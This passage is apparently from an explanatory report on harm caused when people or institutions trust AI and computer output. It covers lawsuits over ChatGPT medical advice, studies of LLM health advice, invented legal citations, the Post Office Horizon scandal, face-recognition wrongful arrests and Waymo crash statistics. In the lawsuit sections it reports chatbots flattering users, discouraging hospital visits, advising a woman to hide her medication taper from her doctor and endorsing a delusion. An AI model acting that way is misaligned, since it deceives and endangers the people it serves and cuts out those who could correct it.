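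People around him gave him better advice. He told ChatGPT that members of his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, and it replied that he was doing something "incredibly brave" that most people didn't understand. A couple of weeks before his collapse, it allegedly suggested that his condition would become serious only after another eight to ten episodes. Hours before the collapse, according to the complaint, he mentioned a tender groin, and ChatGPT said that this was "not something dangerous".

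On July 13 he called an ambulance because he had chest pain and shortness of breath. The hospital found massive blood clots in both lungs (pulmonary embolism). He survived, but for several weeks he needed help to stand, walk and eat. One doctor noted that the patient did not have dysautonomia.

The complaint describes two ways the advice could have injured him. Sitting still for weeks could have caused the clots, as his doctors concluded. The reassurance could also have kept him from getting treatment for clots he already had, since the doctors thought smaller clots might have caused his earlier dizziness. Any clots he had by June 8 formed before he started staying in the recliner, so sitting there can't have caused them. The emergency crew didn't find any clots, and a doctor might not have found them that day either. But he didn't reach hospital for another five weeks, and a scan during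 that time might have revealed them.

It is also hard to tell how much of his immobility was due to ChatGPT, because he was often too dizzy to stand. The evidence that ChatGPT's reassurance delayed his treatment seems stronger. He repeatedly considered whether to see a doctor, asked ChatGPT, and followed its answer instead of the advice of people who knew him.

OpenAI replied that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care, and that treating chatbots as the sole explanation for people's medical decisions oversimplifies the issue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice*. The same article notes that OpenAI invites people to upload their health records to ChatGPT Health.

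### Alleged: a woman who stopped her epilepsy medication

Bowen Wan, who was 31 and had epilepsy, died in February 2026 after reducing the dose of lamotrigine, the drug that controlled her seizures. Her parents sued OpenAI on October 27. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) gives the most detailed account of their complaint. Wan was about to lose her job at Amazon and worried that the drug was making her speech less fluent when she needed to prepare for interviews.

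The complaint alleges that on January 16, ChatGPT gave her a plan to reduce her dose to zero over about 25 days. She had a doctor's appointment on January 29, and ChatGPT allegedly advised her not to mention the plan. At the appointment she declined a blood test that would have measured the drug, and ChatGPT praised her for it. She died on or about February 12, roughly two days after the plan was due to end.

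She averaged more than 1,500 ChatGPT messages a week in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026), republished from The New York Times.

Her parents' strongest physical evidence is a blood sample taken after her death. It contained 0.64 micrograms of lamotrigine per millilitre, about a fifth of the lowest level in the laboratory's stated range, which is consistent with the claim that she had been cutting her dose. The medical examiner gave the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, a diagnosis used when a death has no other apparent explanation. Uncontrolled seizures raise the risk, but people who take their medication also die this way, so the diagnosis doesn't establish whether stopping the drug killed her.

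If the complaint is accurate, the dangerous falsehood was the suggestion that Wan could safely stop the drug without her doctor's knowledge. The drug's American label warns that stopping abruptly may increase seizures and calls for a gradual reduction over at least two weeks, and the alleged plan took longer than that. But the label covers how to withdraw the drug, not whether a particular patient can safely live without it. The advice to keep quiet was not a factual claim, but it excluded her doctor, the person most likely to correct the mistake.

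OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT that was no longer available. OpenAI withdrew that version, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT on February 13, about a day after she died. The withdrawal may make current users safer, but it is irrelevant to whether the advice contributed to her death.

### Alleged: an accidental overdose

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old psychology student in California, died of an accidental overdose on May 31, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on May 12, 2026, alleging that ChatGPT coached him to take a dangerous combination of substances (Insurance Journal, *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose*, 2026). According to ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son’s drug-induced death*, ChatGPT recommended one substance to relieve nausea caused by another.

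The main alleged falsehood is an omission. In Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, the family's lawyers say that ChatGPT did not warn him that the mixture could be fatal, failed to recognise physical signs that he was dying, and did not tell him to get medical help. Such an answer could mislead even if every sentence in it were accurate. His mother says that he trusted ChatGPT and it gave him false information.

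Nelson had been asking ChatGPT about combining substances for months, so he might have taken something dangerous even without its advice. The mixture that killed him contained three substances, and the nausea advice concerned two of them. How misleading that advice was depends considerably on whether ChatGPT had been told that he had taken the third that day.

OpenAI replied that the conversations took place on an outdated version of ChatGPT. It said that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical or mental health care, and that the company had continued to improve how the chatbot responds in acute situations.

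### When the false belief comes first

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in Connecticut. The Wall Street Journal reported that he had spent months talking to ChatGPT about a supposed plot against him and had posted videos of the conversations. When he said that his mother and a friend of hers had tried to poison him through his car's air vents, ChatGPT said it believed him.

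ChatGPT endorsed a false claim that came from Soelberg himself. The man in the bromide case might never have thought of bromide without a chatbot, but Soelberg already believed in the plot. ChatGPT's agreement could still have made him more certain of it or more willing to act on it, since Batista and Griffiths showed that flattery can make even careful reasoners surer of their own guesses. A friend might instead have questioned the story or called for help.

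Severe mental illness can lead to delusions, long hours with a chatbot and violence, so finding them together does not show that the chatbot caused the violence. Soelberg had mental health problems before his conversations with ChatGPT. He and his mother are both dead, so nobody can say what he would have done if ChatGPT had disagreed with him.

Psychiatrists also find it hard to isolate a chatbot's effect on patients who survive. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. The psychiatrists could read her chat logs, which showed the chatbot encouraging the idea. But she had also been taking a prescription stimulant and had hardly slept, either of which can contribute to psychosis. The psychiatrists caution that it remains unclear to what extent such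 cases are new illness or existing illness getting worse.

Soelberg's case therefore only partly belongs with the others. It is good evidence that a chatbot can endorse a dangerous delusion, but it only weakly supports the claim that the endorsement caused the deaths.

### Proving that an answer caused an injury

To show that a chatbot's answer caused an injury, someone has to establish what the chatbot wrote, that the person acted because of it, and that the action led to the injury. Every case is weak on at least one of these points, though which one varies.

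| Case | What did the chatbot write? | Did the person act because of it? | Did the action cause the injury? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium bromide | Unknown, since the doctors never saw the chat | Probably, by his own account | Yes, blood tests confirmed it |
| Wongbandue | Known from transcripts | Almost certainly | He fell on the journey |
| Winters | The complaint quotes it | Partly, though dizziness also kept him still | Probably, but he may already have had clots |
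| Wan | The complaint describes it | Probably, if the complaint is right | Possibly, but such deaths also occur on medication |
| Nelson | The complaint describes it | Disputable, since he already used drugs | Yes, if he took what it recommended |
| Soelberg | Partly known from his videos | Unclear, since he already held the belief | Yes |

Suppose that the wording is known. The probability that the answer caused the injury is then

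P(answer caused injury) = P(no act without the answer) × P(no injury without the act)

where the second factor applies to cases in which the answer did bring about the act. Two fairly convincing links can make an unconvincing chain. If each has a probability of 0.7, the product is 0.49, just short of the "more likely than not" that civil courts usually ask for.

The second factor is close to 1 for sodium bromide, because people hardly ever get bromide poisoning without taking bromide. It is much harder to estimate for an illness that also strikes by chance. If r₁ is the risk of the injury for someone who acts on the advice, and r₀ is the same person's risk if they don't, then

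P(no injury without the act) = 1 − r₀ / r₁

provided that the act never prevents an injury. An act that doubles the risk gives a probability of one half, and an act that raises it fivefold gives 0.8. Sudden unexpected death is rare, affecting roughly one adult with epilepsy in a thousand each year, but its rarity doesn't decide Wan's case. What matters is how many times higher her risk became when she stopped the drug. That depends on how well the drug had been controlling her seizures, which her medical records may show.

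The harm attributed to a false answer also depends on what it is compared with. If Nelson would have taken the same substances without ever opening ChatGPT, the answer did him no harm compared with having no chatbot. But a clear warning when he did open it might have saved his life, so the answer may have harmed him compared with a better one. A lawyer and a public health researcher may reasonably choose different comparisons.

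Chat logs help with the first factor because they can show that someone changed a plan straight after an answer, but they don't show what the person read elsewhere or heard from a friend. Investigators also can't simply repeat the question because, as Eichenberger and colleagues point out, each response is unique and builds on what the user wrote before. OpenAI has also removed from ChatGPT the version that Winters and Wan used, which makes it even harder to repeat their conversations fairly.

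Some apparent cases may also be coincidences. OpenAI says that hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT about health every week, and some of them will fall ill soon afterwards whatever it tells them. A few of those will have received a wrong answer that made no difference, and their cases will look much like those in which a wrong answer caused harm.

### Experiments with invented patients

Random assignment avoids much of this difficulty, because a comparison group shows what people do without a chatbot. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment with 1,298 people and ten medical scenarios about invented patients. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned some to use one of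 three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) and others to use any source they liked.

When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the comparison group on either measure.

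Most of the failure to identify conditions must therefore have come from the conversation, not from missing medical knowledge. Some people left out important symptoms, and others received the right suggestion but did not include it in their answer. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

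Someone can be harmed after consulting a chatbot without believing anything false in its answer. A patient who forgets to mention a stiff neck may get an answer that would be sensible for the headache they described. Another may get a list of five conditions, one of them correct, and wrongly settle on the mildest. Removing every factual error from the chatbot's answers would not prevent either mistake, though follow-up questions about other symptoms might prevent the first.

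However, the models recommended the wrong action in almost 44% of cases even when they had all the details, so a person who described everything and followed the advice would often have done the wrong thing. The errors include both sending people to hospital unnecessarily and keeping them at home when they should have gone, and only the second kind resembles what Winters alleges.

The study is less informative about current chatbots because it tested old models. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT four days after the results appeared. The study is more relevant to the lawsuits, since Winters and Wan used GPT-4o. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but that would do little for people who failed to identify a condition that the old models identified 94.9% of the time. Chatbots that asked better questions could help them more. Bean and colleagues found that neither standard medical tests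 nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how real people would do, so a high score on such a test is weak evidence that newer models have solved this problem.

Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. They gave it written descriptions of 60 medical situations under varying conditions. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but in about half of all the emergencies it recommended less urgent care than doctors thought necessary. Marc Siegel, an outside doctor, told Fox News that LLMs can handle clear-cut emergencies but have "much more trouble with nuanced situations". The test had no human users, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have followed the advice.

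*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar et al., 2025) examined whether people believe medical answers from an LLM. Its 300 participants read answers to medical questions, some written by doctors on a health website and some by an LLM. Doctors had sorted the LLM's answers into more and less accurate ones. Participants could not reliably tell which answers came from the LLM, and they rated its inaccurate answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers. They also said they would be likely to follow the inaccurate advice.

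Saying so on a questionnaire carries no risk, and a person with real symptoms might ask someone else first. But the result makes it less plausible that only unusually gullible people accept bad medical advice. It also suggests that an answer's tone and completeness do little to help readers recognize inaccurate advice, because the inaccurate answers did well on both.

### When medical advice from a model helps

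LLMs can also prevent injuries, particularly when a clinician can check their advice. Korom and colleagues (2025), from the Kenyan clinic company Penda Health and OpenAI, studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool built on GPT-4o that read their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records judged that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without the tool. The two groups' patients did not differ significantly in whether they reported feeling better, so the evidence for better decisions is stronger than the evidence for better health.

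The tool used the same model involved in the lawsuits over Winters and Wan, but the Kenyan clinicians were in a much better position to use it. They could examine the patient, knew which details mattered and could ignore a warning that made no sense. Winters had to judge for himself whether the model had overlooked something.

Bad advice can help someone if it leads them to a doctor. A hospital doctor writing for Biomedical Odyssey, a Johns Hopkins blog, describes a patient whose chatbot made a dramatic recommendation over a mildly abnormal test result. The recommendation was wrong for that patient, but it prompted them to look at their results and ask about them, so the doctor could explain what the number meant before the patient acted on the advice.

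## What happens when lawyers, courts and police believe a machine?

Winters and Wan could have doubted what ChatGPT told them, and doubt might have protected them. A person's own doubt protects them much less when an institution believes the machine. Many people who ran Post Office branches in Britain knew they had not taken the money that a computer showed as missing, but courts convicted them because investigators, prosecutors and juries trusted the computer.

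People in that position depend on somebody checking the output before it does damage. A lawyer can look up a suspicious court citation in minutes, and police can find out where a suspect was on the day of a crime, but a branch manager could not inspect the Post Office's software.

### Court decisions that never existed

The best-known case of invented citations, *Mata v. Avianca*, was an injury claim against an airline. In 2023 the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, also written by ChatGPT. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined them and their firm $5,000, as Charlotin records in *AI Hallucination Cases*. He also made them write to their client and to each judge whose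 name appeared on a fake opinion, punishing them for refusing to correct the mistake as well as for making it.

The fake decisions did not affect who won. Castel dismissed the injury claim on the same day because the client had sued too late. The fake decisions mainly wasted the time of the court and the airline's lawyers, who searched for cases that didn't exist.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, began collecting such cases in April 2025. His database has grown quickly.

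| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | About 120 |
| Late December 2025 | About 712 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

The latest total comes from Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Charlotin's database counts decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or implied, that someone had relied on false material from generative AI. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. He leaves out fake citations with no apparent link to AI and accusations that no court took up. Fakes that nobody noticed are missing too, so the total doesn't measure how many get through.

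It is also an uneven sample of the world's courts. The legal software company Vaquill found that 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed in October were American, and Charlotin told Robert that his American coverage is especially good because court information is easier to get there. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 British cases by the end of October, including suspected ones.

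New cases seem to have declined during 2026. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November, about half the third quarter's pace. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. Lawyers still use AI. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law students on summer jobs used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

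Some of the fall is probably due to delays in finding cases. The database grew by about 1,620 cases between late December 2025 and November 2026, but the quarterly figures for 2026 add up to only 1,390. The other 230 or so must be older cases that Charlotin found late, and he will presumably find more from recent months.

Charlotin himself does not think hallucinations are a major problem for the courts. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. He also developed a program that checks legal references, so he had an interest in reaching a more alarming conclusion. The total is tiny compared with the millions of cases courts handle each year.

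### What the mistake costs, and who catches it

Most people in the database paid far less than $5,000, or nothing. Charlotin lists 50 cases dated between 4 and 18 November 2025. Lawyers were involved in 24, people representing themselves in another 24, an expert witness in one and a judge in one. Courts ordered fines or costs in seven of the 50 and gave a warning or reprimand in 16. Another 14 have no recorded penalty. In the rest, courts took other steps, such as ordering a lawyer to explain what had happened or ignoring the false material.

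The largest bill was $28,000, including $25,000 in costs, for a lawyer in Colorado. A couple representing themselves in Washington state paid $100. A German court reduced an expert's fee to zero. Courts can also remove a lawyer from the case. A federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance dispute and imposed up to $10,000 in costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

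People tend to discover these errors because a citation includes the names of the parties, the court and the date, so anyone with a legal database can check whether the decision exists. The opposing lawyer also has a strong motive to check, since a fake citation embarrasses the lawyer who filed it. If the opposing lawyer misses it, the judge may still want to read the decision before relying on it.

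That protection is weaker when one side has no lawyer. In *Cojom v. Roblen*, a Connecticut case, a lawyer cited three nonexistent decisions against an opponent who had no lawyer. The court noted that, as a result, nobody on the other side was able to point out the fakes. It had to investigate the citations itself, and it fined the lawyer $500.

Legal training does not reliably prevent the mistake. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior Crown prosecutor had cited a non-existent case to the High Court in England. According to the Guardian extract in the Cedar Lounge Revolution blog's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), the citation apparently came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. Two High Court judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory". If the citation did come from such an answer, the prosecutor may not have intended to use a chatbot.

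Some false citations get past the first judge. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a divorce case in the US state of Georgia, a trial judge signed an order that relied on two decisions that did not exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted it. The wife appealed, and a higher court cancelled the order in June 2025. Charlotin also lists a Colombian case in which the Supreme Court cancelled an order because a judge had apparently used AI and included false quotations. Both errors came to light on appeal, which some people who lose a case cannot afford.

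A false description of a real decision is harder to catch than an invented decision, because the reader has to study the decision to spot the error. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware, the defendants complained that a brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal principles. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI to revise it without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the correction removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions in place. The defendants noticed, but a program that checked only whether the cited decisions existed would have found nothing wrong.

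Specialist research tools look up real documents before they answer, which should reduce invented decisions, but they can still misdescribe what they find. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found errors of this general kind in 17% to 33% of such tools' answers. Newer versions may do better. But if better tools mostly replace invented decisions with misdescribed ones, Charlotin's count could fall faster than the number of false statements in court.

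### Money that was never missing

The Post Office's Horizon system was conventional accounting software, not AI. It is relevant here because it is among the best-documented examples of institutions harming people by believing a computer's output, and the legal rule that helped convict those people applies to computers in general.

The Post Office began installing Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied, in its branches in 1999. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of these branches. Horizon worked out how much cash a branch should have, and staff compared that figure with the cash they counted:

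shortfall = (opening cash + recorded receipts − recorded payments) − cash counted

If the Horizon software recorded the same receipt twice, the branch appeared to be short of money even when none was missing. At a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, in 2015, a fault led Horizon to record one delivery of £8,000 four times, so the branch appeared to be missing £24,000. Recounting the cash could not reveal the error, which was in Horizon's record.

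Sub-postmasters' contracts made them responsible for losses, and many covered false shortfalls with their own savings. Others faced charges of theft, fraud or false accounting. There were more than 900 prosecutions between 1999 and 2015, which Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* describes as incorrect. The Post Office had the right to prosecute and brought most of the cases itself, so the organisation claiming the losses was also investigating and prosecuting them.

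### A rule that computers work

Until 2000, English criminal law was more sceptical of computers. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors who wanted to use a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that section in 1999, effective the following year, on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews the law. The commission thought that the requirement was impractical and that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by someone entering the wrong data.

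Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The presumption saves a lot of time when nobody seriously disputes a phone record, but it fails when an error harms someone who cannot see it, as happened at Dalmellington.

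A sub-postmaster could rebut the presumption by producing evidence of a fault, but that evidence was in error logs that Fujitsu held. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out that sub-postmasters had neither the computing knowledge nor the forensic accounting skills to find faults. Even an expert needed Fujitsu's records. To persuade a court to order their release, the defence had to give some reason to think the software was faulty, and the best evidence of that was in the same records.

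Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, did challenge Horizon at her 2010 trial, using an expert witness. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal overturned her conviction in 2021.

Reliability figures for the whole system could also mislead a jury. Horizon handled an enormous number of transactions, nearly all of them correctly, which made any one fault seem unlikely. But prosecutors were not picking transactions at random. They were looking at branches with an unexplained shortfall, and the relevant probability is

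P(software error | shortfall) = e / (e + t + m)

where e is the rate at which software errors create shortfalls, t the rate at which theft does, and m the rate at which ordinary mistakes do. Suppose that in a year one branch in 1,000 has a false shortfall, one in 1,000 has a thief, and nobody makes mistakes. Half of the accused would then be innocent, even though the software had worked properly in 99.9% of branches.

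The evidence emerged only after 555 people sued the Post Office together and obtained records that individual defendants had not seen. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that faults in Horizon had created false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds more.

Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who led the public inquiry, published the first volume of his final report in July 2025. He found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. At least 59 had considered suicide, and ten of those had attempted it. About 10,000 people were eligible for compensation, far more than the number prosecuted, because many had lost savings, homes or businesses without going to court.

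### Was the presumption to blame?

The Ministry of Justice has blamed prosecutors' failure to disclose material that could have helped the defence. There is strong evidence for this. People at Fujitsu and the Post Office knew about some of the faults while trials were going on, and the law already required prosecutors to disclose evidence that undermined their case. If they had disclosed it, defendants could have rebutted the presumption.

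But the presumption also made poor disclosure easier. A prosecutor who does not have to prove that a computer works has less reason to ask its supplier about its faults, which leaves the defence with less to question. The two explanations are therefore hard to separate.

Bringing back section 69 might not have saved the sub-postmasters either. A Fujitsu engineer gave evidence in support of Horizon at Misra's trial, so the company could presumably have supplied a statement that the computer was working properly. A rule that made prosecutors hand over the list of known faults would have helped the defence more.

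In February 2026, members of the House of Lords proposed reinstating section 69, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). That month, Lord Stockwood, a minister, said work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*. Parallel Parliament also recorded a March debate in the Lords on a different amendment, which would have abolished the presumption and guaranteed a reasonable opportunity to challenge computer evidence.

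The government offered to work through court rules instead, and the presumption stayed in place. During the March debate, which Parallel Parliament also records, Lord Beamish complained that ministers had put the matter in the "too hard to deal with" category after asking for evidence the year before. Baroness Kidron asked how someone accused because of a computer fault could defend themselves without proper access to the system. She also worried about applying the presumption at a time when AI systems hallucinate.

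In May, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the criminal courts' rules, approved draft changes on computer evidence for ministers to discuss with interested peers. The minutes, *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026), also record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked. That concern is reasonable, since so many prosecutions now use messages, phone records or other digital material. But the committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), made in June and mostly in force since 5 October, contain nothing on computer evidence, so the presumption remains in late 2026.

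The Post Office is still defending convictions based on Capture, a program that branches used before Horizon. Lord Beamish told the Lords that the first Capture case was going to the Court of Appeal. The Post Office was opposing the appeal, and the convicted woman had already died.

### Arrested because of a face

Face-recognition software converts a photograph into a set of numbers and searches a database for the most similar faces. Police may get a list of candidates even if the person they want is not in the database. If the software always returns a top candidate, then

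P(top candidate is the culprit) = s × t

where s is the probability that the culprit's photograph is in the database, and t is the probability that the software ranks it first if it is there. If the photograph is there only half the time, the top candidate can't be right more than half the time, however good the software is.

Face recognition software chooses candidates by resemblance, so an innocent person it ranks first will usually look a lot like the culprit. A detective who compares the photographs, or a witness who is shown a set of pictures, may therefore confirm a false match. In 2020, Detroit police arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, in front of his family. Software had matched him to a theft suspect, and a security contractor who had seen only video of the theft had picked his photograph from a set. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit's police agreed not to arrest anyone based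 solely on a match, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one.

Evidence that doesn't depend on appearance is a much better check. In January 2025, the Washington Post reviewed eight wrongful arrests and found that police could have ruled out most of the suspects by taking basic steps such as checking alibis, comparing tattoos, or following up fingerprints and DNA.

In June 2026, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reported that the technology had been linked to over a dozen wrongful arrests in recent years. The Florida man is suing several law enforcement agencies, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026). The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher, because defendants don't always learn that police used face recognition, and an innocent person who pleads guilty may never be counted. We can't calculate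 an error rate from these cases because there are no reliable figures for how many searches American police run or how many lead them to the right person.

### The man who was not at the bank

In 2024, police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested and jailed Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following year, after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. He is now suing the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution (ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026)).

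Osorio alleges that Kilmer relied only on a face-recognition match and failed to investigate or verify his identity adequately. He also alleges that the department's own policy allowed officers to use a match as a lead but not as proof of identity. Police were investigating a particular cheque at a particular bank, so they could have tried to establish where Osorio was at the time before they arrested him. This was the most obvious missing check, and it later cleared him.

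A judge normally has to approve an arrest warrant, but this extra check depends on what the detective discloses. In November 2026 a federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, wrote that there was "good reason" to think Kilmer would not have obtained the warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Meredith ruled that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and let the lawsuit continue.

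Kilmer denies wrongdoing. The court ruled only that Osorio may pursue his claim, so what the detective checked remains in dispute. The dropped charges and the alibi are better established than the allegation that the match was the only evidence.

Angela Lipps, 50, who is also suing, spent much longer in jail. US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 while she was looking after four young children. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, had linked her to a bank fraud after a face match. She is seeking $10 million from the city and a detective. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* and CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) differ on whether she spent six months or four in jail. CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, reports that records such as bank data eventually cleared her. The Fargo police deny wrongdoing, according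 to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026).

If bank records did clear Lipps, the police could have asked for them before arresting her. After the arrest, she had to prove her innocence from jail.

### Why some errors do more damage

| False output | Who could check it | What would expose it | When that usually happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | The opponent, the judge or anyone with a legal database | Looking up the decision | Before a ruling, in the known cases |
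| Horizon shortfall | Fujitsu and the Post Office | Fault records and transaction data | Years after the conviction |
| False face match | The police | An alibi or other independent evidence | After the arrest |

A false output can survive because nobody checks it, or because the available check can't expose it. If c is the probability that somebody checks before the damage is done, and d is the probability that the check reveals the error, then

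share of false outputs that survive = 1 − c × d

Checking an invented citation will almost always expose it, so catching the error depends almost entirely on whether anyone checks. Sub-postmasters often did check, recounting their cash and going through their receipts, but they had almost no chance of finding the error without Fujitsu's records. An alibi can be enough to disprove a face match, but in the wrongful arrests nobody checked or the check came too late. Better access to records would therefore have done most to help the sub-postmasters, whereas Osorio needed police to make an ordinary inquiry before arresting him.

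The formula leaves out motive, which seems to matter nearly as much as access. An opposing lawyer gains by exposing a fake citation. The Post Office could have investigated Horizon more easily than anyone except Fujitsu, but finding a serious fault would have cast doubt on its past prosecutions and on the money it had collected. Detectives may also be reluctant to test a match that seems to solve their case. People can also fail to check without any bad motive, as in the puzzle experiments, where they accepted wrong answers that a little arithmetic would have exposed.

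Most fake citations would probably do less harm than Horizon's errors even if they were as hard to detect. A fake precedent usually supports one argument among several, while a false shortfall or face match implicates a particular person in a crime. How easily people can check an output helps explain which errors survive, but the severity of the harm also depends on what they use the output to decide.

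The claim that fake citations usually get caught is also hard to support, because the known cases are only the ones that somebody caught. Researchers could test it by looking up every citation in a random sample of court filings. The Free Law Project, which published Hicks's article, already offers free tools for checking citations against court records. Testing face recognition this way would be much harder, because researchers would need police records of every search, including those that ended in a guilty plea.

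## How does this harm compare with physical harm caused directly by AI systems?

Waymo's driverless taxis had covered 271.3 million miles in five American metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. The company must report its serious crashes and chooses to publish its mileage, so anyone can work out how often its cars are in crashes that injure someone. No chatbot company publishes a comparable figure. This makes it very hard to compare the total harm of each kind, but some differences are still clear, such as how quickly harm follows an error and how many people one flaw can reach.

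### Injuries per mile

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Over the whole mileage, these rates amount to about 180 injury crashes for Waymo, compared with about 1,020 expected for human drivers. About three of Waymo's crashes involved a serious injury or death, while human drivers would be expected to have 58 such crashes. The figures cover every crash in which a Waymo car made contact with something, regardless of who was at fault.

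Waymo calculated the figures itself, but its method has appeared in peer-reviewed journals and outsiders can download the data. The human rates come from police records, weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most. An estimated 32% of injury crashes, many of them minor, are never reported to police, so Waymo raised the human injury rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

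Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Deaths are also too rare for a reliable comparison. The overall death rate on American roads is roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, so average human driving would result in only about three deaths over Waymo's entire mileage.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion by another method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written accounts of driverless crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By that measure, Waymo's crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers. This is a smaller reduction than Waymo's 82% for injury crashes, but it also covers crashes in which nobody got hurt. The study was not fully independent, because some of its mileage data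 came from Waymo.

Many of the injuries in Waymo's count are probably not direct physical harm by an AI system, because other vehicles often run into automated ones. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, analysed 1,493 crashes of automated vehicles for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. The vehicle was standing still in about 60% of the crashes with the automated system engaged, and in 97% of rear-end crashes another vehicle ran into the automated one. An automated car can still contribute to such a crash by stopping unexpectedly. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in 2025 and found that the one most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel fell off.

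Waymo's record is unusually well documented, but it doesn't represent all cars with AI. Many more cars have driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human driver keeps watch. In 2024, NHTSA reported that drivers' foreseeable misuse of one such system, Tesla's Autopilot, had apparently contributed to at least 13 fatal crashes. Some of these deaths probably involved both a machine's action and a driver's mistaken belief about the car.

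Industrial robots have a longer record. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths in 26 years, or fewer than two a year. In most of them, a robot moving under its own power struck a worker, often during maintenance. Most robots of that period followed fixed programs, so the figure is only a rough guide to the harm AI-controlled robots might cause. It also can't be converted into a rate per hour of exposure, because nobody recorded how many hours people spent working near robots.

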